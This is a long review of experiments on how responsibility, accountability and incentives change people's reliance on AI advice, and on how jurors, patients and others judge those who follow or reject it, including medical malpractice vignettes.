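Several studies have found that people who feel less responsible, or who hold the AI more responsible, also make more of the mistakes it leads them into. Skitka's students who said they could off-load responsibility onto the automated aid made more errors, and the people who held the used-car AI more responsible gave up more of their own right answers. There are at least three possible explanations:

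- People who feel less responsible check less, and so follow more wrong outputs.
- People who have followed the AI a lot feel less responsible afterwards, because they did in fact contribute less.
- Something else, such as trust in the AI or doubt about one's own ability, affects both.

Both of those studies asked about responsibility after the task, so they can't separate the first explanation from the second. The drone experiment is good evidence that the second can be right, because the researchers reduced participants' real choice and participants felt less responsible. In the BCG study, the new label changed both accountability and accuracy in the same subgroup, but it could have changed them separately, for example by making the AI seem more competent.

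A study of self-driving cars fits the third explanation better. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* cites growing evidence that AI makes users feel less responsible. But in the study it describes, people generally accepted responsibility for the car, and feeling in control did not significantly affect whether they intended to take over if something went wrong. People who trusted the car more, though, were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take over.

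To test the first explanation, researchers would have to change how responsible people feel without changing the task, the AI or the options. Suppose they tell a random half of users that the decision is theirs alone. Before seeing any AI output, these users rate their responsibility at 5 out of 7 on average, and the other users rate theirs at 4. If the first group then follows 40% of wrong outputs and the second follows 50%, each extra point of felt responsibility seems to reduce overreliance by about 10 percentage points.

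That estimate holds only if the message affected reliance in no other way. If the message also made people suspect that the AI was unreliable, part of the 10 points would be due to distrust. Researchers would need to measure trust too, and check that people hadn't become as reluctant to follow correct outputs as wrong ones. Asking people how responsible they feel might also make them more careful, so researchers should ask only some of them.

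Warning people that they will have to justify their decisions can make them feel more responsible, but it also gives them something to lose. A doctor may check a dose only to avoid looking foolish in front of a consultant, without feeling any more responsible than before. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling a random half of users that the decision is theirs alone and, independently, telling a random half that somebody will question them about it. If the first message reduced overreliance even among people who expected no questions, that would be good evidence that feeling responsible matters in its own right.

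## Does having to answer for a decision change how people use AI advice?

Researchers usually test this by telling some participants that someone will question their decisions or review how they made them, then comparing this group with participants who expect neither. The results conflict. In some experiments, people who had to answer for their decisions followed wrong advice less often, while in others they behaved much like the comparison group. In one experiment, they turned down advice that would have helped them.

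### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Lerner and Tetlock's review gave some reason to expect accountability to help, at least when people know about it in advance and can't guess what their audience thinks. But Cummings (2006) points out in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the earlier studies were about people judging other people, without a machine to advise them. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried to fill this gap by having students fly a computer simulation with an automated aid and requiring some of them to justify their strategies and results.

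The students who had to justify themselves missed fewer problems that the aid failed to flag, followed fewer of its wrong instructions, and did better on the task overall. Kupfer and colleagues attribute the benefit to making people answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Skitka had earlier added the word "Verify" to every instruction with no detectable effect, so perhaps students already knew they could check and needed a reason to do so.

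Cummings, who writes mainly about military systems, took the result as a reason to involve as few people as possible in each decision, because people put in less effort when they share a task. She expects accountability to come mostly from an organisation's structure and policies, and less from screen design.

Imposing accountability did not clearly help professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested airline-style accountability demands on pilots who were used to computerised cockpits, and found no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation had checked it more and made fewer errors.

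That second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the accountability demands but not the feeling of being accountable. For example, half of the pilots might be careful and make two errors per flight, while the other half make four, whatever anyone tells them beforehand. If the careful pilots are also more likely to say that they feel accountable, feeling accountable will go with fewer errors, even though making pilots more accountable would change nothing. As with felt responsibility, making fewer errors could also lead pilots to feel more accountable. Or the feeling may reduce errors, and the experiment may have failed to produce it.

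*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an earlier summary by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), reports the same correlation in parallel studies of students and commercial pilots. Finding it in both groups makes a fluke less likely, but differences in how careful people are could produce it in both.

Pilots may also have had little room to become more accountable. They already answer to an employer and a regulator, and an interview with a researcher adds little. Even students expect some kind of evaluation when they take part in an experiment. According to Kupfer and colleagues, this is why Skitka's team found responsibility hard to vary in the laboratory. If the comparison group already feels watched, an experiment will understate the effect of accountability.

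Two smaller experiments offer weak evidence of an effect. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify people in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Accountability may have protected students from the less reliable aid, or it may have made those with the more reliable aid do worse. The groups were also small, with only 13 students each if they were divided evenly among the four combinations of reliability and accountability.

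According to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), participants in both lines of research had a researcher in the room who acted as an authority figure. A doctor on a night shift has no such person beside her. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. He told half that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data.

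Three of his eleven measures differed significantly between the groups: how many resources people shared, their own score and the automated partner's score. The combined score did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that accountability helped the person and the machine do better together. The accountable group also did not report being significantly better prepared to justify what they had done. Sharing resources with a partner also differs considerably from deciding whether to believe its advice.

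### A warning about errors and a reminder of duty

Kupfer and colleagues ran a more detailed test in 2023. The 93 participants, nearly all students, imagined that they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, they picked five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated how suitable each one was. They had up to ten minutes per job.

The dashboard contained three planted mistakes each time. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could finish the task from the opening screen, but they could find the mistakes only by opening the applicants' pages. They could also read a transcript of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

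A control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that an AI had calculated the ratings, that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check. A third group read about their responsibility. The notice said that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, that the participant was therefore obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that the decision was theirs. It added that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. (They never did. The researchers told them so at the end.)

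| Average per person | Control | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

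The warning about errors made people check more on some measures, but the responsibility notice did not significantly change how much they checked. Neither led people to choose better applicants, though people who had read the warning thought they had chosen better.

In the cost-benefit formula for checking, the warning raised p, the chance that an output is wrong, while the notice was supposed to raise L, the harm to the user from a mistake. A few questions from a researcher may not have raised L much. The notice also told people to verify without telling them that there were any errors to find.

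But the experiment is weak evidence that accountability has no effect. In the first task, the control group opened 8 detail pages, and the confidence interval for the notice's effect runs from about 4 fewer pages to 8 more. The notice could have doubled this kind of checking without the experiment detecting it.

It is also unclear whether the notice made people feel more responsible. People who got the notice scored higher on the question meant to test this (3.5 out of 5, against 2.6 for the control group). But the question was whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law. The other groups had read nothing about that law, so they had an obvious reason to score lower.

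Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the notice failed because people improve when they have to answer for their process, not for the outcome. That doesn't fit well with the notice itself, which told people they would be asked about their reasoning. A simpler possibility is that choosing applicants was too easy for anything to help. Every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, while someone who copied a top five that included both overrated applicants would have got three.

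People who opened more of the applicants' pages made better choices, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but these careful participants may have been better at the task anyway. In the second task, some of the extra checking was also in the wrong place. The warning significantly increased only the time, clicks and page views that people spent on the chatbot transcripts, which did not contain the planted mistakes.

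### Writing a reason for each suggestion

The clearest improvement so far comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), a study of students on a university course about data science in education. Each student spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for analysing data, and the language model GPT-4.1 then offered eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of the suggestions bad. One cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant source of data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

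Some students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. Others also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The main comparison covers 129 students.

| | Click only | Click and written reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to write reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions but not fewer sound ones. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the rise was not significant. When students only had to click, they accepted sound suggestions 16 points more often than flawed ones, and having to give reasons widened this gap to 45 points. Acceptance fell for each of the four kinds of flaw.

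Making a separate decision about each suggestion wasn't enough. In a third group, students could accept the whole list at once, as commercial writing tools often invite people to do, and 32% of them did. Almost as many students accepted everything when they had to click eight times. (The difference between clicking and writing reasons on this particular measure fell just short of significance.)

The reasons students gave were often poor. Those who accepted a flawed suggestion most often gave a vague endorsement, such as "it's reasonable". Others applied a rule of thumb, such as that extra evidence is always good, or repeated the AI's claims about the benefits. One student who rejected bad suggestions used the phrase "Not really necessary" every time.

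Some students rightly rejected the invented theory, but for a bad reason. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned that it might be false. More often, they objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 raised no other objection. One student asked why they would offer evidence against their own side, which is reasoning that would also lead a student to reject an accurate counterargument.

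It seems odd that students improved so much while giving such thin reasons. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the writing may have worked by slowing students down or by hinting that some suggestions deserved doubt. If the hint alone explained the improvement, students should also have rejected more of the sound suggestions, and they didn't. But slowing down could have helped them notice more flaws, even if the writing itself added nothing. Tao and colleagues propose testing this with a group that has to write something equally long that isn't an evaluation.

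Hoffmann and colleagues found that having participants explain their judgements about toxic bugs didn't change how accurate those judgements were. This result may differ from Tao's because nobody was advising Hoffmann's participants. They had to learn a rule, and describing the rule they were using didn't give them a better one. Tao's students were given specific advice, and anyone who read it with the proposal in mind could see some of its flaws. Most students who rejected the illogical conclusion identified what was wrong with it, but spotting the fake theory took knowledge or a search.

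Asking people for reasons gives them an occasion to use what they know, but a doctor who doesn't know that a drug interaction exists will not discover it by writing down a reason. Tao and colleagues worry that students who already knew the most will benefit the most. They couldn't check this because the activity was anonymous.

The activity was also ungraded, and no student would be questioned individually about their reason or face consequences for a bad one, so the students were barely accountable in Bovens's sense. Both groups knew that a class discussion would follow, but only one had to give a reason. Having to give one apparently had more effect than being told to expect questions did for Kupfer's participants.

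Half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, far more than a student would normally get from such a model. At a realistic error rate, written reasons would prevent fewer mistakes for the same effort. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons took a median of about 297 seconds over the eight suggestions, and those who only clicked took about 121, a difference of roughly 22 seconds per suggestion. Suppose a tool gives 100 suggestions, five of them flawed, and the acceptance rates stay the same. Writing reasons would reduce the number of flawed suggestions accepted from about 3.3 to 2.1 and take 37 more minutes, or about half an hour for each mistake prevented. If half the suggestions were flawed, as in the experiment, it would take about three minutes for each mistake prevented.

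Spending half an hour is easier to justify if the mistake is a dangerous dose than if it is a clumsy sentence. The acceptance rates would probably change too, because someone who has written 40 reasons for accepting good suggestions may well write the next one without reading the suggestion.

Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who already have students keep a log of every AI output, with 50 to 75 words on why they used it or didn't. A single class session can't show whether people would keep writing real reasons for a whole term.

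### When somebody reviews how much you used AI

Almog tested a different kind of scrutiny, which made people's decisions worse. He had 220 Americans classify each of 50 blurred images as one of 16 things, such as a bear or a bottle. They chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could switch if it was different. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. One randomly picked round decided whether they earned a $5 bonus, so their only financial interest was in being right.

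Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to find out about the bonus. Half the participants knew from the start that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. They didn't have to defend themselves or even speak, and the caller, Almog himself, had no further power over them.

People who expected this review switched in 39.5% of rounds, compared with 44% for everyone else, and their final answers were right less often (78.2% compared with 80.9%). Their first answers were about as accurate as everyone else's and they took about as long, so expecting the review doesn't seem to have changed how hard they tried.

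Most of the advice that the reviewed group turned down would have helped them. In the unreviewed group, switching raised accuracy from 46.8% to 80.9%, which is 34 more right answers per 100 rounds from 44 switches, or nearly 0.8 per switch. The reviewed group made 4.5 fewer switches and got 2.7 fewer answers right, or 0.6 for each switch they gave up. The advice they declined was therefore a little worse than the average advice people took.

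This is nearly the opposite of the classroom result, in which Tao's students became more selective about which AI advice they followed. Almog's participants mainly became more reluctant to follow it at all. A manager who counted only how often people followed the AI would have seen a decline in both cases and might have called it better oversight.

Almog attributes the reluctance to concern about how one looks. Someone who always follows a machine can look lazy, or as if they contribute nothing. Of the 110 people who expected the review, 42 said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one. Fewer of those expecting the review strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38 against 55), so some may have known that they were holding back.

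The instructions were neutral, so people's move away from the AI suggests they expected disapproval for using it, at least on a task where they were supposed to look at a picture and say what it was. The review could have had the opposite effect, since a person who hardly uses the AI may look stubborn or out of date. In a company whose managers complain that nobody uses the new software, the same video call might have made people use it more.

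Participants' responses to the review varied widely around the average. In an exploratory comparison, AI use fell 9.6 points more among participants from other ethnic groups than among white participants, who showed no response to the review. If this is right, reviewing everyone the same way could disadvantage some workers. But only about 84 participants were in those other groups, and this was one of several ways of dividing the sample, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

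The overall effect could easily be larger at work. Participants had agreed to a video call before they joined, which probably kept out some of the people who would have minded most. They were also never going to meet Almog again, whereas employees see their colleagues every day. AI advice also leaves a record, so a supervisor can count how often a doctor accepted the program's dose, but can't easily find out how much a colleague's passing remark influenced the doctor.

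In professional tennis, the machine reviews the person instead. A camera system called Hawk-Eye can publicly overrule umpires' calls. Almog and his colleagues found that this review can improve umpires' performance, but that being overruled in public also made some kinds of mistake worse for them than others. This resembles Tetlock and Mellers' warning that pressure to account for errors may change which errors people make.

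### Money at stake and nobody asking

Employers often try to make people careful by paying them for results. A worker paid this way loses money for a wrong answer, however good her reasons were, but doesn't have to explain her decision to anyone. Larger rewards reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, and small rewards brought modest gains in Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions.

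Financial incentives did not help in Haduong and Smith's experiment, in which 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Each participant judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three payment schemes. One scheme paid 50 cents for each right answer, another also deducted 80 cents for each wrong one, and the third paid the 50 cents only if the participant answered within 30 seconds. One group saw no explanations for the AI's predictions, another saw highlighted words, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

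Under the threat of a loss, people were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. This measure, called relative self-reliance, fell by 6% among people who saw no explanations and by 8% among those who saw ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT group also switched to right advice 5% less often. The researchers had expected the threat to make people use the AI more appropriately. In the statistical models, the threat was associated with people keeping fewer of their own right answers, but it had no clear effect on whether they accepted right advice.

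The payoffs may explain some of this. With a gain of 50 cents and a loss of 80, a person has to be right about 62% of the time to break even. People working alone on these reviews get about 55% right, so they would lose around 9 cents per review on average. That gives them a reason to look for something better than their own guess, and the AI is the only help available. But the researchers had selected the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, and ChatGPT could write a plausible explanation for either answer.

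The pressure was also fairly mild. Participants were guaranteed $20 an hour, so wrong answers couldn't reduce their pay below that. Stronger pressure might have had a larger effect, but these results don't suggest that the effect would have been better.

Haduong and Smith also describe research by Gazit and colleagues, who surveyed managers in business organisations in 2023. In the managers' answers, the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led them to rely on AI less appropriately. The managers had experience and real responsibilities, which students and online workers mostly lack, but the survey recorded only what they said they would do.

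The contrast between the mazes and the hotel reviews fits the idea that higher stakes help mainly when people have a way to check.

### What people answered for, and to whom

The word "accountability" covers quite different treatments in these experiments. The table compares five of them.

| Experiment | What people answered for | To whom | Audience's apparent view of AI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
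| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Strategies and results | A researcher | Unclear | Fewer errors of both kinds |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Reasons for the final choice | Unnamed questioner, who never came | Wary of unchecked use | No detectable change |
| Tao and colleagues | Each accepted or rejected suggestion | Nobody in particular | Unclear | Fewer flawed suggestions accepted |
| Almog | How often they followed the AI | A stranger on a video call | Officially neutral | Less use of the AI, lower accuracy |
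| Haduong and Smith | Each wrong answer, in money | Nobody | None | Fewer of their own right answers kept |

The results depended partly on what people had to answer for. Students who answered for their accuracy became more accurate. Tao's students had to comment on the merits of each suggestion, and they got better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Almog's participants knew that the caller would look only at how often they switched, so they changed how often they switched and became less accurate. A hospital that reviews how often its doctors override the program should expect them to shift that rate in whichever direction they think the hospital prefers, and to become less accurate as a result.

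Kupfer's experiment is the main exception, because its participants also expected questions about their reasoning. The difference could be timing, since they faced a single set of questions after both tasks and could put off thinking about them, whereas Tao's students had to type something before moving on. Alternatively, Kupfer's participants may have been too few, and their task too easy, for any benefit to show. The pilots are also a partial exception, if they were already as accountable as an experiment could make them.

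These experiments can't show whether what the reviewer asks about matters. They differ in who asked about what, but also in their tasks, participants and quality of advice, and any of these differences could produce the pattern in the table. A direct test would require giving the same users the same AI and varying only what the reviewer asks about.

An even bigger gap is that none of these five experiments compared an audience that likes AI with one that dislikes it. Tetlock's theory makes its most definite prediction about the audience's attitude, which is that people who know what their audience thinks will simply agree with it. Kentucky's judges and the judges facing re-election behaved roughly as the theory would predict, following recommendations when this was easier to defend, but researchers did not control what those judges believed about their audience.

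A hospital could run the missing comparison with simulated patients. One group of doctors would expect questions from a consultant who admires the dosing program, another from a consultant who distrusts it, and a third from a consultant whose views they don't know. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Consultant | Right doses accepted | Wrong doses accepted | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
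| Admires the program | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Distrusts the program | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Views unknown | 85% | 35% | 50 points |

In this example, knowing the consultant's views changes how much the doctors use the program but not how well they use it. Doctors who can't guess what the consultant wants have to think about the dose. If the gap were the same in all three rows, the theory would be little use to a hospital that wants better decisions.

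Dharanikota and Ilango's registered trial on demand forecasting, which is unfinished, divides accountability differently, into liability, auditability and contestability. Broadly, these are whether you can lose something because of a bad result, whether somebody can review what you did, and whether somebody can challenge the decision. Haduong and Smith's deductions resemble a small liability, and Almog's video call resembles an audit.

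The experiments above did not really test contestability. Participants explained their decisions to researchers, on a form or not at all, and never to an applicant they had turned down or a patient who had seen a different dose on the screen. A researcher on a video call will let a participant say nothing, but the patient who saw 10 milligrams wants a reason, and may have her own reason to think the dose is wrong.

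## How do others judge people who follow or reject AI advice?

A patient harmed by a wrong dose can sue, and a jury or an expert then has to decide whether a reasonable doctor could have prescribed it. Few such cases have involved AI so far, so researchers use hypothetical ones.

In a vignette experiment, people read a short account of a case and judge someone in it. The researchers write several versions that differ in one or two details, such as whether a doctor followed an AI program's advice, and give each reader one version at random. The patient suffers the same harm in every version. If readers of one version judge the doctor more harshly, a changed detail is probably the reason.

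The percentages in these experiments are poor forecasts of jury verdicts. Participants read a vignette and decide alone in a few minutes, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating as a jury would. The researchers may also have told them that the doctor's choice caused the harm. Many real claims settle before a jury hears them, although both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind. The differences between versions of a vignette are more informative than the percentages, but expert testimony could shrink or enlarge them.

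### The usual dose or the AI's dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment from March 2020, based on answers from 1,356 American adults. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

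Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law, which favours standard care, would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. But American juries are made up of lay people, and nobody had asked lay people about AI.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults in 2023, and with 248 German doctors in 2023 and 2024. The doctors stood in for the independent medical experts whom German courts appoint and whose opinion often decides the case. Including German lay people helped show whether any difference came from country or profession.

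The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
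| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a 7-point scale.)

In 2020, Americans rated giving either dose 1.2 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose instead of five times that amount raised ratings by only 0.7 points. As a result, they considered it more reasonable to follow the AI's advice and give five times the standard dose than to reject its advice and give the standard dose.

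In Tacconelli and colleagues' study, Americans rated doctors 0.71 points higher for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, but about the same for accepting or rejecting unusual advice. A doctor who rejects standard advice also gives an unusual dose, so the 0.71 combines about 0.42 for going against the AI and 0.29 for the dose. When the advice is unusual, going against the AI still lowers a doctor's rating, but giving the standard dose raises it, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

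The German doctors were the most lenient judges. They penalised rejecting standard advice about as much as Americans did, but the kind of dose made no clear difference to them. The paper concludes that they considered both the dose and the AI, but their ratings fit at least as well with a simpler rule based only on whether the AI's advice was followed. With only 248 doctors, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the dose. The doctors also came from four university hospitals and may have had little experience as court experts. German lay people gave more weight to the dose than to the AI.

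Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American result as a replication. The effect of the AI's backing was in the same direction, but it shrank by about two thirds, from 1.2 points in 2020 to 0.4 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI. The samples may also have differed, since the later study excluded almost half of its American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing.

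Because the harm was the same in every scenario, doctors who rejected the AI's dose harmed the patient with another dose, which made the AI appear to have been right. Readers never saw a doctor who was right to reject the advice. Courts rarely see one either, because a patient who does well has no reason to sue. So readers may have penalised doctors for ignoring good advice, whatever its source.

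A doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely each choice is to cause harm, as Tobia and colleagues point out:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of liability if there is harm

Suppose a jury would find against a doctor in 40% of harmful cases if she followed the AI and 60% if she rejected it. If the AI's dose would harm 10 patients in 100 and hers would harm 4, following the AI leads to 4 findings against her and rejecting it leads to 2.4. Her dose is then better for both her patients and her legal risk. If her dose would harm 7.5 patients, rejecting the AI leads to 4.5 findings against her, so her dose is still better for patients but increases her legal risk. With these invented numbers, rejecting the AI reduces her legal risk only if her dose harms more than a third fewer patients.

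### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

The chemotherapy experiments had no version without AI, so they can't show whether AI helps or hurts a doctor in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that included one. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues used two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors.

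In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when the story mentioned no AI. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Support for the patient therefore rose much more when the AI found the bleed than it fell when the AI missed it.

On these figures, having an AI increases her risk in court from a missed bleed if the AI would have caught more than about a quarter of the bleeds she misses. But she may also miss fewer bleeds with the AI's help, which could easily outweigh the added risk.

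Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong helped the defence. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third if they learned how often scans the AI cleared turned out to be abnormal. Learning the AI's error rate also made jurors less harsh on radiologists whom the AI had contradicted, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right until they are told otherwise.

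Jurors may also have treated the AI's flag as proof that the bleed was visible. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who observed before these systems existed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI flag points out the abnormality before the trial begins. How much the flag should count against the radiologist depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. If nine flags in ten are false, a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right.

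Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how jurors judge her. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When she had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in front of her, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

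Reading a scan twice may make a radiologist look more careful, or it may suggest that she disagreed with the AI for reasons of her own. But it doesn't necessarily make her more accurate. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, judging before seeing the AI's assessment made no detectable difference to people's final decisions. A hospital that adopts double reading could therefore look better in court while still missing just as many bleeds. Double reading also takes time, which AI is supposed to save. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

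Baird worries that this pushes radiologists to go along with the AI. He argues in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that a radiologist who contradicts the AI and turns out to be wrong will have that held against her.

### Patients and clients

Patients often have to judge a doctor before anyone knows whether the doctor was right. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. One group heard only from a radiologist. The other groups also got an AI's estimate of cancer risk, which was the same as the radiologist's, higher, or lower.

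| | No AI | AI agreed | Radiologist wanted more testing than the AI | Radiologist wanted less testing than the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with her advice (1–6) | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.63 | 4.01 |
| Would choose the follow-up she advised | 63% | 63% | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of her as a provider (1–10) | 7.45 | 7.55 | 7.58 | 6.82 |

People judged the radiologist less favorably only when she advised less testing than the AI. This may have little to do with trust in AI. The AI estimated a 5–15% chance of cancer and she estimated 1–2%, so a patient could reasonably want another scan no matter who gave the higher estimate. To separate caution from deference to AI, the study would have needed a version in which a second radiologist disagreed with the first. The lower rating of her as a provider is harder to justify, because the story didn't reveal who was right.

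People can lose trust in an adviser who makes a mistake, even when an AI catches it before it does any harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their university courses with a simulated adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and then either the adviser found the mistake by checking a rule book or an AI caught it. The final timetable was always correct.

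Without AI, people rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. When the adviser asked an AI to check, the ratings were 83 and 67. Catching the mistake did not increase people's trust in the AI. The adviser seemed to lose slightly less trust when an AI was involved, particularly when the AI checked automatically, but the study was too small to establish this.

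The researchers infer that people still held the adviser responsible, but they measured trust, not responsibility. A student can decide that an adviser is careless and go elsewhere without blaming him for anything.

### Punishment for following selfish advice

In the experiments so far, the professional was trying to help someone. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied people who acted selfishly after an AI had encouraged them to.

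Some participants chose either to keep £4 or to keep £2.40 and give £1.60 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, they received advice from GPT-4, advice from another person, or no advice. Then 633 Americans judged these choices and could spend some of their own money to fine the person who had chosen. Each penny they spent took three from that person. About one in ten evaluators would have a decision carried out, so the fines could be real.

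| Person who kept the £4 | Average fine |
| --- | --- |
| Received no advice | 65p |
| Followed an AI's selfish advice | 52p |
| Followed a human's selfish advice | 52p |
| Ignored an AI's advice to be generous | 72p |
| Ignored a human's advice to be generous | 75p |

Selfish advice was therefore an equally good partial excuse whether it came from an AI or a person. Each evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice and choice, which may have made the advice stand out more than it would in a single real case.

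Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all with the person who chose) to 100 (all with the advisor). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human advisor and 35.7 for an AI. Evaluators thus assigned slightly more responsibility, by about 2 points, to people who had followed an AI.

Leib and colleagues discuss why this difference in responsibility did not show up in the fines, but it may have been too small to detect. Between people who followed a human's selfish advice and people who ignored a human's generous advice, responsibility differed by 22 points and the fine by 22p. At that rate, a 2-point difference in responsibility should change the fine by about 2p, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

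### Paying to punish people who used AI

People may also object to someone using AI at all. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested how strongly they object. Workers earned a £1 bonus for correctly counting certain emojis, such as frogs among broccoli, in five crowded grids. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right. Then 491 people in Britain each received 40p and could spend some of it to destroy the workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5p and brought the spender no gain.

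On average, participants destroyed 10% of the bonus of a worker who had no access to a language model. For workers who had used one, the share rose with each additional task, from 14% for one task to 36% for all five. The median for all five was 20%, so a minority who punished harshly pulled the average up. Participants who often used language models themselves increased the punishment less as the worker's use went up.

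Workers who said they hadn't used AI still faced some suspicion. People destroyed 11.5% of the bonus when a worker reported never using the model, and 9.7% when they could see that the worker hadn't used it. The researchers call this small difference a credibility gap. Workers who admitted to using the model for every task lost 32% of the bonus, slightly less than the 36% lost by those whose use was visible.

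The workers were allowed to use the model, and nobody lost anything when they did. The objection seems to be that they hadn't earned the money, and people also rated workers as lazier the more they used the model. That objection is stronger for counting frogs than for most jobs, because the task requires almost nothing but effort. A patient, for example, cares more about getting the right dose than about how hard the doctor worked to find it. The study didn't include workers who got the answers from a friend, so it can't show whether people were punishing AI use in particular or any shortcut.

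Almog's participants, who used the AI's advice less when they expected a review, may therefore have been right to expect disapproval.

### Does the nearest person absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest human protects the system and the company behind it.

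The experiments above give Elish's claim only limited support, mainly because they didn't test its central condition, that the person blamed had little control. The cancer doctor could have given either dose, and the person who kept the £4 could have given some of it away. Both had a free choice, so blaming them is ordinary accountability. To test the claim, researchers have to vary how much control the person had and see whether blame falls as control does.

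However, in some results, part of the blame shifted to the AI when people followed its bad advice. This happened both in the chemotherapy cases and in the fines for selfishness. The people judged most harshly were those who rejected advice that later looked right, and they had also exercised the most control.

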